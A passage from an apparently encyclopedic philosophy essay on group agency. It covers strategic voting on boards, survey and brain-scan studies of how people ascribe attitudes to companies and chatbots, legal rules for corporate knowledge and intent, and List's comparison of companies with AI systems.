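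A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one. Suppose a company intends to close one of its five plants and leaves the choice to a regional manager, who picks the one whose foreman once insulted him. A different manager acting on the same company intention would probably have kept that plant open, so the grudge made the difference to which plant closed. List and Menzies argue that the facts of each case determine whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one, or the reverse.

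In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Shapiro agrees with List and Menzies that the exclusion problem depends on a slanted view of causation, but thinks they put too much weight on whether a higher-level cause is sensitive to lower-level details.

Companies raise a further difficulty, because the individual-level cause need not be the exact state of everyone involved. It could be the broader fact that enough people with authority over the plant were committed to closing it. That fact also makes a difference, since the plant would have stayed open without it. A realist can say that this fact is the company's intention. The realist and the reductionist then agree about what closed the plant, but disagree about whether to call it an attitude of the company. List and Menzies show that a company's intention, if it exists, could be a cause. This solves the exclusion problem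 but does not rule out Ludwig's kind of reduction.

### Directors who vote against their own beliefs

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) objects that realists have overlooked what members do when they know how their group makes decisions. Moen works out how individuals can control the result by voting strategically, which means misreporting their beliefs to get the outcome they want.

Moen's example is a committee deciding whether to give a lecturer a permanent job. It has the same structure as the case of the three directors, where an honest vote on the two premises commits the company to a plant that B and C think will lose money.

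Suppose B and C care most about stopping the plant and know how the others will vote. Each then votes against the premise he or she accepts.

| | Demand will hold | Costs will fall | The plant will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | No (believes yes) | No | No |
| Director C | No | No (believes yes) | No |
| Company | No | No | No |

The votes no longer conflict, so the procedure has nothing to correct. The company rejects the plant, as it would have after a direct vote on it.

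B and C might instead care most about the premises they accept. B may want the company to go on record as expecting strong demand, for example, because B runs the sales department. They will then vote honestly on the premises, and the company will build. If the board votes directly on the plant, they have a reason to vote *for* it, because a company that rejects the plant has to give up at least one of those premises to stay consistent. Moen concludes that the members' priorities, and not the procedure, settle the matter:

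| | B and C care most about the premises they accept | B and C care most about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| The board votes on the premises | The company builds | The company does not build |
| The board votes on the plant | The company builds | The company does not build |

If so, the choice of procedure stops making a difference once the members respond to it. List and Pettit think this choice gives the group some autonomy from its members.

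But the procedure matters again if B and C have different priorities. Suppose B cares most about stopping the plant, while C cares most that the company accept that costs will fall. If the board votes on the premises, B votes against both and C votes honestly. The company accepts the claim about costs but rejects the one about demand, so it does not build. If the board votes directly on the plant, C supports it to protect the claim about costs, A supports it too, and the company builds. The members have the same beliefs and priorities in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the procedure. Moen is right that the votes will be consistent in a mixed group like this one, but wrong to conclude that the procedure never matters when members have such priorities.

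Moen also points out, in the work on fictional agents, that someone has to decide what the board votes on. If B chairs the meeting and puts only the plant on the agenda, the company rejects it. If B puts the two premises on the agenda and lets the board infer its decision from them, honest voting leads the company to build. Moen attributes either result to B. If the company builds, B must have cared most about getting the board to accept the claim about demand.

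If we infer B's priorities from the result, this explanation will fit any result, so it cannot show that B controlled it. We would need separate evidence of those priorities, such as what B told a colleague before the meeting. Agenda setting and strategic voting can also work against each other, as Moen notes. B cannot get the plant built by choosing the agenda if the other directors change their votes in response.

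### How far manipulation can go

Strategic voting is possible under almost any procedure. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a voter get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for groups that judge connected claims, such as "demand will hold", "costs will fall" and "both will happen". If a rule accepts every consistent combination of opinions, always produces complete and consistent group judgments and responds at least minimally to the votes, it is open to such manipulation unless it makes one person a dictator.

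These theorems show only that opportunities to manipulate a vote exist. To take one, a voter also needs a reason to lie, and usually some idea of how the others will vote. Dietrich and List therefore distinguish a rule that nobody can manipulate from one that nobody has an incentive to manipulate, given what the members want. For example, board members who care only about the premises have no reason to lie when they vote on them.

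List and Pettit accept that a group agent has to cope with strategic voting. They suggest matching the procedure to what the members care about, or encouraging a culture in which members respect honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen replies that the first solution leaves the members' priorities in control. The second works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval and actually disapprove of dishonest votes. Moen doubts that they will disapprove when most of them like the result, as on the board, where only A would have a reason to complain.

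Directors who lie do face some other problems. B may have to explain to the board why demand will collapse, a month after telling it that demand was strong. Moen also concedes that if members simply preferred to vote honestly, the procedure would determine the group's judgments, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. The disagreement is then partly about how often real members vote honestly, which we cannot learn from the theorems.

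### When a group rejects what all its members believe

Strategic voting can also make a group's judgments false. Moen imagines a political party with three members, all of whom believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. The party will support cuts in emissions if it accepts this claim and two others: that cuts would not harm the economy, and that they would not intolerably restrict people's freedom. One member thinks cuts would harm the economy and another thinks they would restrict freedom, so both oppose them. Neither knows exactly how the others will vote, so to be safe, both vote against all three claims. The party then officially denies that emissions cause warming, although every member believes they do.

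List and Pettit describe another way this can happen. If each member expects the others to deny a claim, and would rather conform than be honest, they may all deny it.

Moen argues that such cases are a serious problem for anyone who relies on the intentional stance. An interpreter must be able to explain a false belief, but the party's evidence was neither misleading nor hard to get. According to Moen, we can understand the party's judgment only by looking at why its members voted as they did, and a group that often behaves like this is not an agent.

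However, an outsider might find the party easy to predict. Like many people, it opposes cuts in emissions and denies the evidence that would support them. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen considers a comparison with Linda, who ignores the evidence about warming because she does not want to consume less. Moen replies that Linda, unlike the party, does not contain agents who deliberately misreport their beliefs. That difference is real, but it concerns how the false judgment came about. An interpretivist who looks only at outward behaviour can treat the party and Linda alike, and predict that both will dismiss the next report on warming.

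A realist who is not an interpretivist can also say that the party does not believe what it has voted for. If the party quietly moves its headquarters away from a coast it expects to flood, its official denial looks more like the tobacco company's advertisements than like a belief.

### Whether the pattern survives

Moen's examples show that members can influence what their group decides, often dishonestly. We have to look at what the group does after the vote to decide whether this influence removes the group-level pattern.

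When B and C vote strategically, the company officially expects demand to fall, although A and B both think it will hold. Suppose the sales department then lowers its targets and the buyers order less steel. The company is now acting on a view that most of its directors reject. The directors' motives explain how the company came to adopt this view, but to predict what it will do next, we need to know the view itself. Realists emphasise the gap between a company's judgments and its members' beliefs, and strategic voting has *widened* it here.

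The pattern would disappear if the directors treated every vote as a separate contest. Next month B might vote that demand will hold, to protect the advertising budget. The company would expect weak demand when it planned factories and strong demand when it planned advertising. No single view of demand would explain both decisions, so we would have to explain each one by what the directors wanted at the time. Moen's argument is strong against such groups, which are probably common. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* recommends that political scientists keep explaining legislatures and parties through individuals, because treating them as agents hides strategic voting and agenda control. That seems like good advice for bodies whose members openly compete with one another.

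It is less clearly right for large companies, where most employees never vote on what the company thinks. Employees can still mislead the company. Salespeople, for example, may understate next year's sales to get easier targets. But if the finance department notices, it can add 10% to every forecast, and the company's estimate may then be accurate even though no salesperson reported honestly. Realists can account for members who misreport strategically in this case because the company has a way of correcting for them.

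Moen also replies to the comparison between members and neurons by pointing out that neurons do not act strategically. This gives us a reason to look inside groups more often than we look inside heads, but it doesn't show that we lose nothing by looking only at the members. Moen accepts that higher-level and lower-level explanations of the same event can complement each other, but argues that in practice the group-level explanation fails too often to be of much use. Moen supports this claim about frequency with invented examples and theorems, not with observations of actual boards.

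*Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) takes the argument further, claiming that members control their group's attitudes through strategic behaviour and are therefore responsible for what the group does. But B could not have stopped the plant without C, so each director's influence on the decision does not show that any one of them controlled it.

A group's view can differ from its members' views even when nobody acts strategically. Moen discusses a case from Dietrich and List in which a group leaves different questions to different experts. In a version adapted to the plant, the market researchers decide whether demand will hold, and the engineers decide whether costs will fall. The researchers think that demand will hold but costs will not fall, while the engineers think that costs will fall but demand will not hold. Everyone therefore expects the plant to lose money, but the company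 combines the two expert judgments and builds it. Moen calls this a very special case. It must be rare for every member to reject the company's conclusion, but companies routinely divide questions among experts.

If we asked everyone at this company whether the plant would be profitable, we would predict the wrong decision. We would predict the right one if we knew what each department had concluded on its own question and how the company combined the answers. A reductionist can include all of this in an explanation that refers only to individuals and the rules they follow. For a functionalist, a company's belief consists of people following rules to combine evidence into a conclusion and then acting on it, so the reductionist's explanation already includes the belief.

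## Experiments on how people ascribe attitudes to groups and machines

People still say that a company believed or intended something, even though reductionists may be able to explain everything it does through individuals and their rules. Since the 2000s, psychologists and experimental philosophers, who test philosophical claims with surveys, have tried to find out what people mean by this.

### Sentences that sound natural

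In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published a study in which people rated ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five were about states such as believing and intending, and five about experiences such as joy and pain. Sytsma and Machery (2009) report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that the average scores ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the first five and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the others. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily ascribe beliefs and intentions to a company but not feelings.

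The part about belief and intention has held up. When Sytsma and Machery gave the sentences to 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh, "Acme Corporation intends to release a new product this January" averaged 6.5, and a sentence about what the company believes averaged 5.8. They objected to the conclusion about feelings, arguing that people may find it odd to call a company joyful simply because a company cannot smile or laugh. In a separate group of 22, a sentence about Acme suing a rival averaged 6.2 and one about Acme eating a burrito averaged 1.2, so people do distinguish between what companies can and cannot do.

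Knobe and Prinz's wording was also flawed. "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" averaged 1.9 and "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, but the second sentence both drops the word "feeling" and adds what the company is upset about. When Sytsma and Machery moved the ruling to the sentence with "feeling", the order reversed. That sentence averaged 3.9 and the other 3.0, a difference just short of statistical significance. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, tested this more thoroughly with twelve groups, including McDonald's and a sorority, and twelve matching individuals. Words like "feeling" mattered little, but adding context made the sentences about groups sound more natural, with no detectable effect on those about individuals.

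These results only weakly support a literal reading of "Acme believes", because participants were judging how a sentence sounds, and metaphors can sound natural too. All of the scores are consistent with the view that talk of company beliefs is always metaphorical.

Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian suspected that reluctance to attribute minds to groups might be partly a Western habit, so they compared Americans with people in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong participants distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than the Americans did. The comparison is limited because, as Arico notes, the surveys were in English and the Hong Kong participants were students on English-language courses.

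### The group or its members

People who say that Acme believes something may just mean that people at Acme believe it. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that this distributive reading is the usual one. Some of their data concern pronouns, since people tend to use plural ones when thinking of a group's members. Plural pronouns are fairly weak evidence, because many English speakers call any company "they".

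Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested the distributive reading more directly. They recruited 116 students and faculty outside a Yale dining hall and gave each person eight short stories. In four, every member has an attitude that the group arguably lacks. In one of these, the members of an organisation that fights the death penalty share an interest in American history before the Civil War, so they set up a historical society with exactly the same members. The question is whether the historical society wants to fight the death penalty. The story closely resembles Gilbert's example of the Food Committee and the Library Committee.

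The other four stories reverse the pattern. A community association has to choose music for an event. Some members want punk and can't stand classical, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. This story has the same structure as the one about the hiring committee that chose Adams.

After each story, a third of the participants answered a question about the group ("Does the Community Association prefer…?"), a third about whether any member had the attitude, and a third about whether each member did. They answered on a scale from 1 ("No") to 7 ("Yes"). In stories like the one about music, the average answer to the group question was clearly above the midpoint, and people asked about the members agreed much less. Which question someone received accounted for about 62% of the variation in the answers. In stories like the one about the historical society,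 people agreed more when asked about the members, and the question accounted for about 42% of the variation.

Most participants therefore seem to share Gilbert's intuition about the two committees rather than Lackey's, and the simple summative account does not describe how they use the words. This is better evidence than the Acme ratings because participants were judging whether something was true, but it is compatible with much of what Phelan and colleagues claim. Jenkins and colleagues wrote stories in which the group's attitudes differ from its members'. In most everyday cases they don't differ, so people could read most sentences distributively and switch when the facts require it. Jenkins and colleagues themselves mention an earlier finding that people will say a fraternity got drunk if each member got drunk in his role as a member.

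One set of participants said the association preferred classic rock and another set denied that its members did, but nobody answered both kinds of question, so we don't know whether anyone would assert both together. By "prefer", the first set may also have meant that the association had *chosen* classic rock, which rejectionists and Ludwig would accept. In another story, an organisation knows how to build a space shuttle although nobody in it does. That sounds right, but knowing how to build something is an ability, and a group can have an ability that its members lack for the same reason that four people can lift a piano that none of them could lift alone.

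Small changes in wording also matter. In *The Paradox of Group Mind*, Cooley, Payne and colleagues found that people generally attribute less mind to groups than to individuals, but that the gap largely closes when a group is described as "people in a group" rather than "a group of people".

### Brain scans

The second experiment by Jenkins and colleagues tested whether people think about a company's beliefs the same way they think about a person's. Three areas of the brain respond strongly when people consider what someone else thinks: the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the right temporo-parietal junction. The last is especially informative because it responds much more to beliefs than to other facts about people, such as their appearance, and words for mental states are not enough to activate it.

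Nineteen people lay in a scanner and read 180 statements. A third were about a person, such as "George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was going down". Another third were the same except that the subject was a company, United Food Corp., and the rest reported what the statistics showed, without mentioning anyone. The researchers located the three areas in each participant with a separate task that compared stories about people's beliefs with stories about things like out-of-date photographs.

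All three areas responded more to the statements about people and companies than to the statistics. Responses to people and companies did not differ significantly in any area, and were almost identical in the right temporo-parietal junction.

The participants also predicted behaviour without reading any words for mental states. Some predicted whether United Food Corp. would recall asparagus that might be contaminated or cover up the incident, and others answered the same question about Hailwood. Again, the responses to people and companies did not differ detectably. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because activity in the right temporo-parietal junction was on average about the same as at rest in both cases, and the experiment included no predictions about inanimate things for comparison.

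Nineteen people are also too few to rule out a modest difference. Contreras, Schirmer and colleagues ran two scanning experiments (*Common brain regions with distinct patterns of neural responses during mentalizing*) and found that thinking about groups and about individuals involves the same regions but produces different patterns of activity in them. The two results are compatible, since a region can respond equally strongly on average to two things but with a different pattern of activity for each.

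Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been thinking about the company's employees. They consider this less likely because the statements about companies mentioned no individuals. They also cite their first experiment, and earlier research finding that the more people think of a group as having a mind, the less they think about its members' minds.

Even if they are right about that, the scans cannot show whether participants literally believed in group minds or treated them as a useful fiction. George Hailwood and the people in the stories that the researchers used to locate the three areas are all invented. If these areas respond to people whom nobody takes to be real, their response to United Food Corp. doesn't show that participants thought it really had a mind. The result does count against the idea that "United Food Corp. was sure" is a dead figure of speech that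 people process as a remark about statistics.

### Harm that no director wanted

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good. Knobe's 2003 experiments found this in judgments about individuals, and it is now called the Knobe effect. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) tested whether it also occurs in judgments about groups. In one version of the first experiment, a board hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment, replies that it doesn't care about the environment, and goes ahead. In the other version, the programme helps the environment. Participants rated from 0 to 8 how far they agreed that the board had harmed or helped the environment intentionally.

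Later versions were meant to stop participants from thinking about individual directors. The average ratings were as follows.

| What participants read | Participants | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board says it doesn't care about the environment | 65 | 7.48 | 1.29 |
| Every director opposed the programme, but the board adopted it | 102 | 6.94 | 3.81 |
| As above, and the chairman announced the decision | 103 | 7.10 | 4.38 |
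| Three named directors either supported or opposed it, but a fixed procedure settled the matter | 411 | 7.01 | 4.61 |
| A company, ACME Inc., started the programme; no board or director appears | 206 | 6.79 | 4.10 |

In the second version, about three-quarters of participants who read about the harmful programme judged the board to have harmed the environment intentionally, although each director had tried to stop it. Michael and Szigeti conclude that ordinary people are collectivists, who think a group can intend things in its own right.

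The experiment with named directors makes this less clear, because Michael and Szigeti also asked about the directors. Averaged over the harmful and helpful programmes, the directors' ratings fell from 6.01 to 5.08 when they were opposed, while the board's fell only from 6.00 to 5.61. So judgments about the board depended less on what the directors wanted than judgments about the directors did, and the difference between harm and help remained after Michael and Szigeti controlled for judgments about the directors. But 5.08 is still above the midpoint, so participants tended to say that the directors had *intentionally* brought about something they had tried to prevent and had no power to influence. Participants either did not quite believe the story or were using the word partly to assign blame. In both cases, this is not a clean example of a group with an intention that its members lack.

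Doing something intentionally also differs from having an intention to do it. The board in the first version wants profits and is indifferent to the environment, so harming the environment was never its plan. The experiments show that people apply the word "intentionally" to boards and individuals in a similar way, but they don't show that people think a board can have a plan of its own.

Michael and Szigeti accept that ordinary people "may simply be wrong" about groups, but they argue that anyone who thinks only individuals can intend things now has to explain why so many people think otherwise. That demand seems reasonable when made of philosophers who say that people literally ascribe intentions to groups and are mistaken. Ludwig has less to explain, because he does not think people are widely mistaken when they talk about what groups do. A fictionalist can say that participants were joining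 in a familiar pretence.

Deflationists gain the most from these studies, because it matters a great deal to their view that ordinary people say yes when asked whether an association prefers something. But neither Jenkins and colleagues nor Michael and Szigeti asked participants whether they would stand by their answers if someone objected that an association cannot *really* prefer anything. If most would back down, the ordinary criteria would support group attitudes less than the ratings suggest.

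### Chatbots

Researchers have often asked people whether language models have experiences, but less often whether they have beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious and other mental experience to ChatGPT. The more often people used ChatGPT, the more they attributed to it. The models have changed so much since then that the study is mainly useful as a record of early opinion.

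*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) covered 40 mental capacities, including intentions. The researchers varied what participants learned about language models, using messages based on those in the media. Presenting the models as companions changed which capacities people attributed to them. Survey answers may therefore partly reflect the last description of the technology that participants came across, much as people's attributions of mind to a group depend on the wording of the question.

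People who have talked to the same kind of chatbot can also disagree about whether it is an agent, as participants did in a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff cited in Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* (2025). Timaite and Castelle hold that agency is always something that observers ascribe, and that it can vary with the observer. Interpretivists would not go that far, since they think an ascription's success does not depend on who makes it. The disagreement is a bigger problem for deflationists, because if competent speakers apply the word "agent" differently to the same chatbot, the word's ordinary criteria may not yet settle whether the chatbot is an agent.

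It is harder still to tell whether people mean such ascriptions literally. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people are especially likely to take the intentional stance towards language models because, until recently, almost everything that could hold an open-ended conversation was human. It also cites older research showing that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the computers are artificial. Someone might therefore thank a chatbot, say that it wanted to help, tick "has intentions" on a questionnaire, and still deny that it literally wants anything.

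Jenkins and colleagues could compare a group with its members to learn what people meant when they ascribed attitudes to the group, but a chatbot has no members to compare it with. Researchers could instead tell participants that the chatbot does not really intend anything, then see whether they already believed this and whether hearing it changes what they expect the chatbot to do next.

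## Legal practice: how courts decide what a company knew or intended

In a criminal trial, the finding on what a company intended can decide whether it pays a large fine, whereas people who answer a survey question about a company's intentions lose nothing by being wrong. The prosecution therefore has to prove intent, and the defence has a strong reason to dispute it.

Many offences require the defendant to have known or intended something. When the defendant is a company, the court has to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. Walker (2015), in *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law*, calls this a problem of attribution.

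### An employee's mind or a director's

US federal courts take a broad view of whose knowledge and intent count as the company's. Under a rule called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty if an employee, even quite a junior one, commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The US Supreme Court upheld this approach in 1909, in a case about a railway whose assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for a sugar company.

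English courts have traditionally held that a company has the state of mind of the few senior people who are its "directing mind and will". This is called the identification doctrine. In 1956 Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, in which some people are the brain and others are "nothing more than hands to do the work". In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a customer had to pay full price for washing powder that a Tesco shop was advertising at a discount, because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco escaped conviction because the House of Lords held that the manager was "another person" and not the company.

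A large company may have almost nobody like that. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Corporate Prosecutions*, such a person needs full discretion to act independently of the board on the matter in question. Taylor Wessing's *Law Commission paper on corporate criminal responsibility* (2023) describes a 2018 case in which even the chief executive and finance chief of Barclays did not qualify.

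The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand, loosened the doctrine. Meridian, a Hong Kong investment company, had briefly become a large shareholder in a New Zealand company, and the law required it to disclose this once it knew. Its chief investment officer and a portfolio manager knew, because they had used funds under Meridian's management for a takeover scheme of their own, but the board and managing director did not. The judges held that Meridian had known, because otherwise a company could avoid disclosure if its board paid little attention to what its investment managers were buying. For this law, the knowledge of whoever had acquired the shares with the company's authority counted as the company's knowledge. Lord Hoffmann, delivering the judgment, wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such",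 only the rules about whose acts count as its acts.

The UK has since changed its criminal law. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes if a senior manager committed them. On 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced this with a rule for all offences. A company now commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, with an exception for some conduct abroad. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The finance chief of a bank would almost certainly qualify, but the manager of one supermarket among hundreds probably would not.

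### Adding up what employees know

US banks have to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 such withdrawals at one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time he handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the cash in one lump sum. The bank did not report the withdrawals. A jury acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers but convicted the bank. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987).

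The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew through their work, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that the jury could then convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The appeals judges answered that companies divide knowledge into parts, and that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had put those parts together.

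The jury could not add up employees' intentions in the same way. To find that the bank acted wilfully, the jury had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Employees also suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker trying to avoid the reporting rules. If the jury believed the former teller, it did not need to add up different employees' knowledge, so the case is weaker support for that method than its fame suggests.

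### Reading intention from the system

Australian courts can sometimes hold a company responsible without finding a guilty individual. Under the federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove that a company authorised or permitted an offence by showing that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, defends a more general theory called systems intentionality. Companies have no natural minds, so they act through systems of conduct, policies and practices. Bant argues that these systems both reveal and constitute a company's state of mind.

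Bant's usual example is a cook following a cake recipe. We can tell what the cook intends without knowing what anyone is thinking, even if a helper beats the eggs while daydreaming or follows the steps only because he wrongly thinks they will ruin the cake. If the cook claims to be making a cake but repeatedly produces pancakes and never changes the method, we conclude that the cook intends to make pancakes.

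A company's relevant system is what its staff actually do, which may differ from its official policy. Bant thinks a court may assume that the company knows the critical features of its system and means to operate it. A company that says the result was a mistake should have to prove it, for example by showing that an employee sabotaged the process.

Two of the seven judges in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) reasoned similarly. A college whose students paid with government loans removed safeguards from its enrolment process, although it knew this risked enrolling people who were unsuitable or did not realise what they were signing up for. The court unanimously held that this was unconscionable, a civil breach of consumer law. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable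 conduct* explains that the court reached this result without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to be harmed.

Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and Justice James Edelman separately reached a similar conclusion. Bant suggests that two other judges may have endorsed Gordon's analysis, but accepts that the court's endorsement was only partial. Any knowledge in the college's system was also held by at least one person. The court also held the college's former acting chief executive liable because he had been knowingly involved.

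### One missed report, four methods

Suppose a customer of another bank withdraws $18,000 by presenting three cheques for $6,000 together. The teller believes that the reporting limit applies to each cheque separately. A trainer at head office knows that staff must add the cheques together, but has never heard of this customer. The directors know nothing about the withdrawal. The bank pays branches a bonus for keeping large customers. Over several years, tellers have stopped running a daily check that would have caught the unreported withdrawal. Is the bank guilty of wilfully failing to report?

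A court that looks for one guilty employee will acquit the bank, since the teller made an honest mistake and the trainer knew nothing about the withdrawal. A court that looks only at directing officers will also acquit. If the court adds the employees' knowledge together, it will find that the bank knew it had paid out $18,000 and had to report this. But neither employee meant to break the law, so the court could convict only if knowledge were enough for the offence.

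On Bant's approach, the bonuses and the abandoned check are part of a practice that regularly leaves large withdrawals unreported. If this continued for years without correction, the court could find that the bank intended it. The verdicts change if the bank is otherwise well run and one person breaks the rules:

| What the court looks at | Knowledge divided, check abandoned | Well-run bank, but the teller knowingly stays silent | Well-run bank, but the chief executive orders silence |
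|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee's state of mind | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| A directing officer's state of mind | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if the board left the matter to the chief executive |
| Employees' knowledge added together | The bank knew, but there is no intention | Guilty, because of the teller's intention | Guilty, because of the chief executive's intention |
| The bank's system | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |

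The teller at the well-run bank is like the saboteur in the kitchen, so the bank could plausibly say that its system had failed. The chief executive's case is different because Bant counts a company's lines of authority as part of its system. Under the UK's senior-manager rule, the bank would be guilty only in the chief executive's case, even if the board had kept the decision for itself.

### Which theories the methods fit

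When a court convicts a bank because of what its teller or chief executive intended, it has found only that person's intention. A reductionist can say that "the bank intended it" is shorthand for this finding and a rule about when companies must answer for their staff. Ludwig could explain the rule much as he explains a press officer's announcement, where one person's act counts as the company's.

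Adding up employees' knowledge does not fit the summative account well, although it sounds similar. Quinton required all or most members to hold the same belief, and in the case of the three cheques nobody believed that the bank had to report the withdrawal. The method doesn't fit functionalism either, because the teller's and the trainer's information was never combined to guide anything the bank did. The bank was not even aware of the breach in List's sense, since it had no way to call up the combined information and act on it. The First Circuit argued that a company should not escape liability by dividing knowledge among its staff, which is a good reason to treat a bank *as if* it knew but does little to show that it did.

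Systems intentionality is much closer to realism and interpretivism. An interpretivist would also look for the bank's intention in a pattern of conduct, and a functionalist could add that the bonuses and working practices guide what the bank does. But the cake example differs from the bank's case in an important way. We can infer what the cook intends from the recipe because the cook chose it, whereas nobody at the bank decided to abandon the daily check.

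Edelman wrote of systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant worries that requiring such authority would send courts back to looking for a responsible individual, and argues that a long-standing practice can itself show that a company has adopted the system. An interpretivist could agree with Bant. A sceptic will answer that bad habits can spread through an office without serving anyone's purpose, including the company's. Edelman also wrote that the law treats a company as though its system were a natural person, which a fictionalist could accept.

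### Why a court might choose one rule over another

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that tobacco companies' literal responsibility is a reason to believe they literally have intentions. This inference is weak because judges and legislators often choose the rules for deciding what a company knew or intended for reasons that have little to do with minds.

Walker describes the 1993 prosecution of a Tesco company for selling an 18-rated video to a boy of 14. The company had a defence if it neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to believe that he was under 18. The court decided that the relevant knowledge was the till assistant's. This makes sense because directors do not see the customers, and the age limit would achieve little if only directors' knowledge counted. But in 1971 a court had decided that a shop manager was too junior to count as Tesco. The difference between the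 decisions reflects the different laws the courts were applying, and the purposes of those laws, rather than a change in the nature of companies.

The UK also had practical reasons for its new rule. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explains that prosecutors had struggled to identify a directing mind in large companies, while small firms with one or two directors were easier to convict. Suppose a senior manager who is not a directing mind destroys evidence to obstruct a police investigation. On 28 June 2026 this crime would not have made the company guilty under the identification doctrine. A day later it would have under the new rule, even if the company's plans had not changed.

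Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) points out that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its senior manager's offence, and it would be strange to infer from that liability that the company intended to defraud itself.

Legislators can also avoid the question of what a company intended. Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that someone working for it commits for its benefit. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the organisation need not have intended the fraud or known about it. It has a defence if its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable. Courts can therefore hold companies literally responsible without finding that they believed or intended anything.

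None of this shows that corporate attitudes are fictional. Courts use convenient rules for individuals too, and those rules don't cast doubt on whether people have minds. In the Bank of New England trial, for example, the judge told the jury that it could infer knowledge if a defendant had consciously avoided learning about the reporting requirements. Hoffmann's remark about "the company as such" is not decisive either, because he was describing the company as a legal person, which Pettit already accepts may be a juridical fiction.

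Legal usage is harder for deflationists to explain. Given the same facts about the three cheques, a court in Boston could find that the bank knew it had to file a report, while a court in London applying the identification doctrine would find that the bank did not know. A deflationist has to say either that the criteria for corporate knowledge vary from place to place or that "knew" is a technical term in court. If it is a technical term, these cases are weak evidence of its ordinary meaning.

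Trial evidence may be more useful to philosophers than the verdict. On 7 August 1984, investigators told the Bank of New England that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the latest, from 31 July, but it reported none of them until May 1985, after a grand jury had issued a subpoena. Realists and interpretivists both care about how an organisation responds when someone points out that it is breaking its own rules, and nine months of inaction is some evidence that the bank did not want to report a good customer. One would also expect such a delay if several people at the bank had each hoped that someone else would deal with the problem.

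## The same options applied to language models

Philosophers had debated for decades whether companies have beliefs before people began to ask what chatbots believe, and most of the possible positions were already available. One of the main realists about companies had compared them with machines before chatbots became popular.

### List's parallel

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) takes the conditions for agency that he and Pettit illustrate with a small robot and applies them to both companies and AI systems. Because an agent can meet these conditions whatever it is made of, List recognises three kinds of "hardware": biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in companies. He suggests that a company is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips.

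The parallel between companies and machines depends on separate claims about each. For companies, List argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that we may provisionally believe in whatever our best explanations require. Rupert and Moen would dispute the first claim. For machines, someone has to show that a particular system has the kinds of states List's conditions require. His examples were mostly driverless cars, drones, trading systems and the like, and he allows that weaker systems may be only advanced tools. The parallel gives anyone who accepts his conditions a reply to the objection that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs, but it does not show that any chatbot has beliefs.

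One of List's referees pointed out that he has no theorem about machines to match the results about voting. He replies that he doesn't need one. A company's attitudes depend on what its members think and do, so a realist has to show that they are not just the members' attitudes. A machine's designers only cause it to be as it is, much as parents influence a child who grows up to be a separate agent.

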